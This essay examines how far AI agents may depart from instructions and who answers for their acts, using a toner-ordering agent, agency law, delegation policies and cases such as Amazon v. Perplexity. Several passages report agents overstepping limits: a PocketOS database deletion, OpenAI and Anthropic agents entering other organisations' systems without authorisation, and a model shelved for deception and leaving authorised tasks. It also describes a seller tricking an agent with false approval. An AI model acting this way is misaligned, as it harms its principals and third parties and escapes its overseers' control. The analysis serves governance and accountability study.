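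An agent's classification can also change while its program stays the same. If the firm closed and nobody took over the mandate, a toner agent that kept placing orders would presumably become autonomous. The new label makes more sense as a warning that no principal is left to answer for the agent, since the change would be absurd if autonomy were something the agent had achieved. The paper assigns responsibility to the current owner in such cases and recommends that every agent have an identifiable owner who can shut it down.

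### Does the word mislead?

Chiodo's main worry is practical. For Kant, autonomous beings can deserve blame, so people who call machines autonomous may be trying to shift their own responsibility onto "scapegoats". Google, for example, displayed the wrong university affiliation for Chiodo and answered each correction with an identical email from a no-reply address. The error disappeared only after Chiodo asked a person at a former publisher to update an old web page. Chiodo's university also kept using an automated system to assess publications, although the system often misjudged exceptions such as articles in humanities journals.

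These examples show people relying on automation even when it works badly, but they are weak evidence about the word "autonomous", because nobody had to call either system that for people to rely on it. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity is closer to what Chiodo fears, although the argument failed.

Tollon also wants to drop the word, for two other reasons. The first comes from Richard Alterman, who noted that developers repeatedly take a system out of operation, fix it and restart it, so people and machine jointly produce its behaviour. People therefore deserve much of the credit and blame, but the system may still act independently, just as a surgeon who returns for training between operations still makes decisions during them. Tollon's second reason is that Johnson's moral sense of autonomy depends on a disputed theory of free will, which holds that human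 choices are free because prior causes do not determine them.

Tollon gives the example of a military drone that carries out a strike alone, at a location somebody has programmed in. The people there turn out to be civilians, not terrorists. The drone acted autonomously in the engineers' sense, but the mistake was human, and nobody would hold the drone morally responsible. Calling the drone "autonomous" therefore shifts blame only if people assume that autonomy and responsibility go together, as some do. Tollon quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's remark that they "go hand in hand".

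Avoiding the word has a drawback too, because it can hide real independence. The 100 cartridges were delivered because the toner agent misread a form that nobody at the firm had seen, while making a choice that the firm had left to it. If the agent is only a tool that carries out the firm's intentions, the delivery looks like either the firm's decision or a breakdown. A firm that thinks of the agent this way may see no need to supervise such choices. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, raise a harder case, asking whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Somebody who refuses to describe programs as independent in any sense cannot ask this question.

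A fuller description would address both worries better than banning the word. An incident report that reads "the agent autonomously ordered 100 cartridges" leaves out the firm's part in the mistake, and calling the agent a tool leaves out the agent's part. A more accurate version would be "the firm let the agent order on credit without approval, and the agent misread the pack size."

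## How far an agent may depart from its instructions

Suppose a manager tells the toner agent to order ten cartridges today from Hartley, the firm's usual supplier. The agent finds that Hartley cannot deliver for two weeks, while another seller can deliver the same cartridges tomorrow at the same price. The agent could order from Hartley anyway, switch sellers or ask the manager. The best choice depends partly on why the manager named Hartley, which the manager did not explain.

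### Open and closed delegation

This instruction is close to a closed delegation, because it fixes the item, quantity, seller and day. The firm's original mandate, to keep the office in toner for a month on $2,000, was open. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish two ways a delegation can be open. The principal can leave the plan to the agent, as the firm did when it let the agent choose sellers. The principal can also let the agent decide whether and when to act. "Order toner if we look like running out" is open in the second way, because the agent has to work out what counts as running out.

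An agent with an open task also has to search for a plan, apply it and sometimes choose between alternatives, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call meta-actions. The principal may hand over the checking as well. When an agent orders cartridges, for example, the manager could count them personally, have the agent or a third party confirm the delivery, or not check at all. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, an agent becomes more autonomous as the principal specifies less of the task, delegates more decisions or gives up more of the checks.

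They argue that no delegation to an autonomous agent can be completely closed, because the agent always has to monitor and adjust its own actions as it goes. The delegation has to be more open still because the principal doesn't know the local facts. The manager, for example, chose Hartley without knowing about the delay, which the agent discovered only at the checkout.

The agent may also know nothing about the rest of the firm's plans, so principal and agent can carry out a plan that neither fully knows. An agent that changes its own part of the plan cannot be sure what else depends on that part. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept this as a drawback of delegating to a capable agent. Such an agent obeys less quickly and less passively, and its results are more likely to differ from what the principal expected.

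### Five levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify departures by comparing what the agent does with the principal's wider plan. They set aside agents with goals of their own, so every departure in their scheme is an attempt to help. Suppose the manager tells the agent to buy ten cartridges from Hartley. The manager wants the printers to keep running through a busy month, and intends to order two new drums (the parts that transfer toner to the paper) once the cartridges arrive. The table shows how the agent might respond.

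| Level | Relation to the instruction | What the toner agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does exactly what the principal delegated | Orders ten cartridges from Hartley, although they will arrive late |
| Overhelp | Does more, without changing the principal's plan | Orders the ten cartridges from Hartley, and the two drums as well |
| Critical help | Changes the plan but achieves the results that matter | Orders the ten cartridges from the other seller |
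| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Orders the cartridges and the drums from the other seller |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the principal overlooked, instead of completing the task | Orders nothing, because new printers that take different cartridges are arriving on Monday |

The level depends on the instruction as well as the act. Under the firm's original mandate, which did not specify a seller, buying from the other seller would be literal help. A firm can therefore avoid many departures by specifying less, but it then has less control over the agent's actions.

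Most departures cause no conflict, because the principal expects some initiative. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, the agent is entitled to do something if both sides know that the principal is committed not to oppose it. A well-meant departure can still go wrong because the agent lacks information. Somebody else at the firm may already have ordered the drums, so the office ends up with four, or the manager may know that the other seller's cartridges leak.

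The manager might object because choosing suppliers was the manager's job. The agent could then be right about the delay, price and quality and still have exceeded its role. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect serious conflicts of this sort particularly in organisations, where people have different roles.

The scheme describes departures well but gives an agent little guidance on when to depart from its instructions. An agent that always did whatever it judged most helpful would sometimes choose hyper-critical help. If its judgement was wrong, the principal would get neither the requested action nor the intended result.

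### Reading instructions as the principal would

A human purchasing assistant in the same position would have a legal rule to follow. Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, actual authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". An official comment, which Kolt quotes, requires the agent to infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". Under another comment, similar to Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument about openness, the agent must still decide what to do when the time comes to act, even if the instructions are detailed and clear.

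Kolt applies the rule to a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not specify the platform, the kinds of transaction, the customers or the marketing. Kolt concludes that an agent's authority can change, and that the principal and agent work it out through repeated interpretation and contact.

A principal may leave such gaps deliberately. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, notes that the principal may expect a trained agent to decide better at the time, or may realise that nobody could list every contingency. DeMott uses the duty of loyalty as the benchmark for interpreting instructions. An agent may not exploit a gap to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent, so if the toner agent's instructions left doubt about sellers, it could not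 resolve that doubt in favour of one that pays its developer.

Drawing on DeMott's work, Kolt adds that interpreting an instruction can sometimes mean departing from its explicit terms, and that an agent sometimes has a duty to ask for clarification. DeMott also raises the harder question of whether an agent may ignore a preference that it considers misguided and that makes no economic difference to the principal. For example, the manager might simply like dealing with Hartley.

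For the toner order, the rule gives different answers at different levels of help:

- Switching sellers is within the agent's authority if it can reasonably believe that the manager named Hartley out of habit and cares more about having toner. If the agent knows that the firm has a contract with Hartley, it cannot reasonably believe this. When the manager is a short message away, asking is usually safer.
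- Buying the drums is probably outside the agent's authority. The manager might welcome them, but they are a separate purchase and the agent can buy toner without them.
- If the agent knows about the new printers, it should tell the manager. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, agents must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know the principal would want. The manager can then cancel the order, and the agent does not have to overrule anybody.

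Under this rule, an agent's authority depends on what it could reasonably believe when it acted, not on whether the act turned out to help. A reasonable switch to the other seller would have been within the agent's authority even if that seller went bankrupt before delivering. The agent would have lacked authority to buy the drums even if they turned out to be exactly what the office needed, though the manager could approve the purchase afterwards.

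The rule works best when principal and agent share much of the same background. A longtime assistant at the firm may know that the manager once had a terrible argument with the other seller, whereas a language model has only its training, its instructions and whatever the software around it retrieves. The Restatement's comment acknowledges that even human agents may depart from instructions because they see them from a different perspective.

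Kolt suggests training "humble" agents, which are uncertain about what their principals want and therefore more likely to ask. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude already stops to ask fairly often, especially on complex tasks, but the data do not show how often it guessed wrong when it should have asked.

### Writing the latitude down in advance

Engineers can avoid some of these judgements by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) say in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that teams often bury such decisions in prompts, tool definitions and settings. They propose two documents that would set the decisions out for review.

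In an Agency Justification Record, a team explains why it needs an agent at all. A task is a strong candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of the steps in advance.
- The work involves free text or ambiguous information that defeats simple rules.
- The agent has to inspect, change or coordinate external systems.
- The agent or a supervisor can detect a poor course of action before it does harm.
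- The team can limit the harm, for example with approvals or reversible actions.
- The team has named a measurable advantage over simpler methods, and a way to verify it.

Arora and colleagues apply the criteria to a hospital system that coordinates patients' discharge, and it meets all six. Separate agents reconcile medication records, deal with insurers and bookings, and draft instructions for patients. The team commits in advance to reducing delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A proposed agent for reviewing computer code fails four criteria because its steps are largely predictable, its input is structured, it only reads one source of code, and the projected gain is small. The team should use a model with a fixed prompt instead.

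The toner agent might fail too. Arora and colleagues rule out an agent if a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, and a standing order for ten cartridges a month might be adequate. The firm would need a reason to expect better results from an agent, such as prices that change a lot from week to week.

They also rule out an agent if its actions are "irreversible or high-stakes". Read literally, this would exclude their own hospital system, since a medication error could injure a patient. They presumably accept the system because clinicians must approve its work. The condition would make more sense if it covered only actions an agent can take without approval.

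If the team goes ahead, it writes an Agentic Delegation Policy, which sorts the agent's possible actions into three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent can act without human review. In the advisory tier, it can propose an action but must wait for approval. In the prohibited tier, it may never act, whatever instructions it receives. The hospital system may read a patient's chart unaided and draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may not sign a discharge order. The toner agent's policy might look like this:

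| Tier | Actions |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Check the stock, request quotes, and order up to $500 of toner from an approved seller |
| Advisory | Place a larger order, use a new seller or buy on credit |
| Prohibited | Spend more than $2,000 in a month, or change the firm's payment details |

When Hartley could not deliver, an agent with this policy would propose the other seller and wait. It would not have to guess why the manager had named Hartley. The policy would also have applied to the order for 100 cartridges, because the agent bought them on credit.

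Besides tiers, the policy specifies when the agent must stop, what it may remember, when it should ask or hand over, and how the team will test and update it. Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is a decision about requirements, and that leaving this decision unspecified is a common source of runaway behaviour. The hospital system must stop if chart data are still missing after two hours. The policy also covers combinations of tools, since two tools that are safe separately may be dangerous in sequence. After a model upgrade, the team must retest the boundaries between tiers as well as the agent's accuracy.

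Falcone and Castelfranchi's point about ignorance applies to the policy too. Nobody can list every action an agent might consider, so Arora and colleagues put anything outside the delegated domain in the prohibited tier. This is a sensible default, but somebody still has to decide what the domain includes. Paying Hartley a $15 delivery charge is probably part of ordering toner, but signing up for a yearly membership that makes delivery free may not be, even if it would save money. Ordinary code can check whether an order exceeds $500, but it cannot easily check whether buying a membership is part of ordering toner.

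Arora and colleagues took advice from two senior practitioners on both documents but have not yet tested them on real systems, so it is unclear whether teams would keep the policies up to date or whether agents with such policies overstep less.

### Permission and authority

Engineers enforce many of the limits on an agent's discretion through access permissions, which are the passwords, payment limits and tool settings that determine what it can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo, and permissions that last only as long as the task, and may require a person's approval, for high-stakes ones. It also recommends that a permission specify the operation, such as reading certain rows of a database, instead of giving access to the whole database.

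An agent that delegates part of its work should pass on only the permissions that the subtask requires. If the toner agent has a second agent collect quotes, the second agent needs the product list but not the payment card.

Tomašev and colleagues would also base an agent's permissions on its record. A new agent might have a low spending cap and need approval for every purchase, while one with a good reputation could work with little intervention. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Falcone and Castelfranchi had already argued that trust in an agent should vary between aspects of the same task. A manager might trust the toner agent to compare prices but not to judge whether a cheap cartridge will damage the printers.

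A permission depends on how somebody has set up a computer system, whereas authority depends on what the principal has led the agent to believe. An agent can therefore have either without the other:

| | The firm has given authority | The firm has not given authority |
|---|---|---|
| **The system allows it** | The agent orders toner from Hartley | The agent buys a $400 coffee machine with the firm's card |
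| **The system blocks it** | The manager approves a new seller, but nobody adds it to the harness's list | The agent tries to spend $2,500, and the payment check stops it |

The coffee machine is the most troublesome case. Kolt quotes the fiduciary law scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people can use a delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. The firm can cap the amount on the agent's card, and perhaps restrict the type of shop, but the agent could still use the card to buy toner the office does not need.

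Attackers can exploit this difference by tricking a program into misusing its valid permissions, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. For example, a seller could falsely tell the agent that the manager had approved 50 cartridges. The agent would order them with the firm's credentials, and every password check would succeed, although the firm never authorised the order.

An agent could also make this mistake without any attacker, by assuming that because a password works, the firm wants it to use the password. An employee with a key to the stockroom would not normally conclude that they could take the stock home.

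### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Tomašev and colleagues also consider how easily an agent's actions can be reversed. Drafting an email is reversible, but their examples of irreversible actions include sending one, executing a financial trade and deleting a database. If an agent fails at a reversible subtask, the system can automatically reassign it to another agent, but if the subtask is irreversible and critical, the system should stop immediately or bring in a person.

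Reversibility can also help an agent decide whether to ask about an unclear instruction. Let *p* be the probability that the agent has misread the instruction, *L* the loss that the firm could not recover, and *c* the cost of asking. As a rough rule, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose the ten cartridges cost $800, interrupting the manager costs $10, and there is a 5% chance that the manager would not want them from the other seller. If the seller accepts returns for a $20 fee, the expected loss is 0.05 × $20 = $1, so the agent should go ahead. If the sale is final and the firm could not use the cartridges, the expected loss is 0.05 × $800 = $40, so the agent should ask.

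But the agent has to estimate *p* itself, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent that put the chance of a misreading at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $8 on the final sale and not ask. A fixed rule to ask before every irreversible purchase would interrupt the manager more often, but it would not depend on the agent's confidence.

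Fixed limits matter even more when the potential loss is large. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS. An agent whose credentials let it read and add records but not delete them cannot delete the data, however it interprets its task.

Developers also test whether their models stay within their assigned tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A firm that upgrades its agent's model should therefore not assume that the new model will stay within its mandate as well as the old one did.

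Buyers often have little public evidence about an agent's safety. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 of 30 deployed agents and no third-party testing for 23. As they point out, developers may have run tests without publishing them, but buyers cannot rely on results they have never seen.

### Agents that obey too readily

An agent can also do harm by following an instruction it should have questioned. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI systems, which comply with any request that does not trigger a prohibition.

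The danger grows when agents delegate to one another. Suppose the manager asks for cheap toner that will not damage the printers. The toner agent asks a sourcing agent for the cheapest compatible cartridges but leaves out the condition about damage. The sourcing agent then asks a third agent for the lowest price on anything that fits, and the third agent finds some badly refilled cartridges, which leak. None of the requests looks harmful, and the last two agents do exactly what they were asked to do.

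To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should recognise when a request is ambiguous in context, even if it breaks no rule, and then challenge it or ask a person to confirm it. This is more cautious than critical help, because the agent raises the problem and lets the principal decide whether to change the plan.

Current models may be reluctant to question their instructions, since they tend to follow them and agree with whoever gives them. Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to the "authority gradient" in aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience makes communication harder. Junior staff may not voice their doubts, and senior staff may give incomplete instructions because they overestimate what the juniors know. A highly capable agent could make the same mistake when it delegates to a weaker one.

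Friction, such as an agent's questions before it acts, takes time. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, predictable and unimportant tasks, the overhead of careful delegation may exceed the value of the task. If the toner agent asked six questions before every order, it would be easier for the manager to order the toner without it.

### A user's permission on another firm's site

A principal's permission may not be enough when an agent works on someone else's system. The leading test is Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in Assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. Amazon does not want the Assistant to do this, even though the users do.

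Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. A 2016 decision by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported its case. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026) explains that under this decision a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and that the company's access is unauthorised if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

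Perplexity appealed, and the judges found it hard to choose an analogy. At the June hearing, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that nobody had designed the 1986 law with AI in mind.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges called the Assistant "a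 tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

As McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges also worried that, if Amazon were right, people could face criminal liability just for using an agent. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, therefore supported the narrower reading.

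WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA. The ruling does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's objection. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court focused on who accessed Amazon's site, not on whether Perplexity had authorisation. The judges expressly limited their decision to the meaning of "access" on the record before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

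In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that the ruling leaves users unsure whether Amazon might pursue them instead. He also expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does, because a provider that helps enough could itself be the one accessing the site, and it is unclear how much help that takes. An agent that logged in to Amazon from its provider's own servers might well be a different case from Comet.

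The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

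Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon also complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it had said the assistant could not see people's passwords. Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a seller's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's.

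The same problem could arise when the agent buys toner. The firm can authorise its agent to buy from Hartley, but it cannot waive Hartley's terms. If those terms prohibit automated purchases and the firm has accepted them, the agent could put the firm in breach of contract even by doing exactly what it was told. An agent that notices such a term should tell the manager before ordering.

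## Who is accountable for what an agent does

If the toner agent breaks Hartley's terms of sale, Hartley will complain to the firm. The firm may think the complaint should go to the company that sold it the agent, or to the developer of the model inside it. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and answer for it, and liability is its legal form, the duty to pay compensation or accept punishment. A human purchasing assistant can explain a bad order, apologise for it and lose a bonus over it. When a program places the order, those responsibilities fall to several people, who may disagree about who has which.

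### Three questions about one order

The mistaken order for 100 cartridges shows how differently lawyers, software engineers and AI researchers approach the same event.

| Who is asking | Question | Likely answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Who must answer for the order and pay? | The firm, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake | The mandate, the messages and what each side could reasonably expect |
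| Software engineers | Which component or decision caused it? | The harness did not check orders on credit, and the form counted in packs | Code, settings and logs |
| AI researchers | Why did the agent enter 10? | It may have missed the pack size, or copied the number from its task without reading the form closely | Repeated trials with altered forms |

A court can make the firm pay without finding out why the model entered 10, and an engineer can add a check on credit orders without knowing who paid. If a researcher discovers that the model tends to skip small print, that explains the choice but doesn't show that anybody was careless. It is a mistake to use the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. For example, "the model misread the form" is a reasonable explanation of the order, but the seller can't tell from it who will pay.

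Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, similarly complains that the word "rogue" does not explain how an agent acquired the power to do harm. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, an engineer would want to know why the agent could find a powerful credential in an unrelated file.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes, according to one well-known argument, nobody can fairly answer for what a machine did. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, started from ordinary machines, whose operating manuals list what they will do and so transfer control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. People who burn down their house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In both cases, responsibility goes to whoever had control. The argument then runs as follows:

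1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so its makers cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
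4. Neither the makers nor the operator therefore have enough control over some of the machine's acts, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible for those acts.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody is justly responsible.

Matthias supported the second step with a history of programming. Someone who writes ordinary code can inspect every line, so any error is the programmer's. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and there may be no boundary between its training and its use. The program has to make mistakes to improve, so its creator must permit them.

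In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Even a mathematical proof that such lifts eventually reach the shortest possible average wait would not have made this particular wait predictable.

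The toner agent fits the argument only partly, because its model's weights usually stay fixed while the firm uses it. But its notes and the messages it receives change how it behaves, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do with an unfamiliar order form.

The argument's weakest step is from unpredictability to lack of control. The lift's manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait, but could have programmed a maximum wait of five minutes. The firm could likewise have blocked orders on credit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as separate. In another footnote, he dismisses statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. That is true, but insurers and courts routinely deal with risks that they can estimate only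 as rates.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the first step of his argument is much more plausible for blame and criminal punishment than for compensation. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees do in the course of their work, even if they chose those employees carefully and could not have foreseen the mistake. There could therefore be nobody to blame for a harm even after somebody has paid for it. Matthias accepts that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, so compensation is not the hardest part of the problem.

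### Making the deployer answer

The usual answer is that whoever deploys an agent and profits from it is responsible for what it does. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, and a company whose human agent signs contracts is bound by them. If the company could avoid liability for mistakes by using software, it would have a reason to replace its staff with programs.

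This argument is based on incentives and on fairness, since the company already keeps the gains from its agent's good decisions. It does not require the company to have foreseen anything. It can also apply by analogy, even though a program cannot legally be an agent.

The reply is less clear about who the deployer is. The firm uses the toner agent, but another company may host it and a third may supply the model, and all three profit from it. Schneier's own example is a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases, and he asks whether Visa will take responsibility when an agent buys something its user does not want.

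### Two companies and their wrong answers

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The dispute began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. A linked page on the same site gave the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

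The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and ordered the airline to pay the $650.88 difference, plus interest and fees.

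The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, though Schneier attributes it to Air Canada. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but had not explained why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission".

The case is good evidence that a company cannot blame its chatbot, but weaker evidence against Matthias's argument. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, so nobody established that it had learned anything or was hard to predict. The tribunal found the airline careless, so a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might do better under the same rule.

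A German court's June 2026 ruling on Google's AI search summaries concerns a system closer to the kind Matthias had in mind. According to Schneier, the court held Google liable for false summaries and rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It considered the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google's own system writes the summaries as new text, whereas an ordinary search result points to somebody else's words.

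Google can estimate how many of its summaries will be wrong, though it cannot predict which ones. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time and calculates that, at more than five trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number is lower. A company that knows roughly how often its system will make mistakes still has enough control to decide whether and where to run it and how much to spend on improving it. Schneier treats the ruling as one that might be overturned. If it stands, Google could not avoid liability by showing that nobody could have foreseen a particular sentence.

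In both cases, the company that published the answer was an obvious defendant. Neither decision settles how a deployer and an outside model developer should divide the cost.

### Laws against blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

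This matters for negligence claims, in which a defendant is normally liable only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. AB 316 stops a defendant from using autonomy as a complete defense, but still allows evidence that the agent was unpredictable. The toner agent's vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent ordered 100 cartridges on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable vendor would have anticipated the mistake. That argument is close to Matthias's second step.

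The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which almost directly contradicts Matthias's fourth step.

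In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child and injures them. Matthias suggested that nobody might be responsible. Under the directive, however, the family would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury, but they would not have to show that the manufacturer could have predicted the galloping.

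The executive in the lift would get nothing, however, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not missed business. The firm could not use it to recover the cost of its toner either, since only individuals can claim. Manufacturers are also not liable if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though a country can remove this defence. A developer would probably struggle to use it for a language model's misreading of a form, because the tendency to make such mistakes is well known, even if the particular mistake was unpredictable.

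Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has rejected the idea that agents are accountable for their own actions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He thought that describing agents as if they were people helped companies avoid liability for outcomes they had caused, and he preferred using existing consumer protection and product liability law to passing new laws.

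Ferguson's comparison works best when the tool does what someone told it to do, but nobody told the toner agent to buy 100 cartridges. A firm could agree that the agent is a tool but argue that it malfunctioned, and might then blame the manufacturer.

Ferguson has also been reluctant to punish companies merely for supplying a tool. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing program could generate fake reviews. He argued that other people's possible misuse of the program was not enough to justify the penalty. The FTC later withdrew the order. The two positions are compatible if the person who directs a tool is responsible for it first, but that leaves the developer's responsibility unclear when nobody has directed the harmful act.

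### What lawyers concluded after Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Alston & Bird (2026) wrote that if a person had knowingly done the same thing, it would have been a crime under the CFAA, the US hacking law at issue in Amazon's case against Perplexity. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether a company could be liable under the same law when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

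Most of the difficulty concerns intent. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that the current statute would not be the place to look for a charge.

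The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool and treated its access as the user's. A court could similarly call OpenAI's agents tools and treat their access as OpenAI's, but it would still need somebody at OpenAI who had the necessary knowledge.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. People find the situation odd because the same acts would look criminal if an employee had done them. But a court can recognise an employee's intentions, while current law does not recognise a program as having any. Sartor's proposal to let courts attribute beliefs and intentions to programs would make the substitution easier, though it would be much more controversial in a criminal trial than in a dispute about the price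 of a ring.

Developers may find it harder to plead ignorance as incidents accumulate. Cohen and colleagues note that soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this. Ryan Calo, whose view the Tech Policy Lab summarises, agrees that it should now be easier to prove a company could have anticipated an incident, but doubts a criminal case would succeed. Calo thinks the company would have to be at least reckless, which Calo explains as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway.

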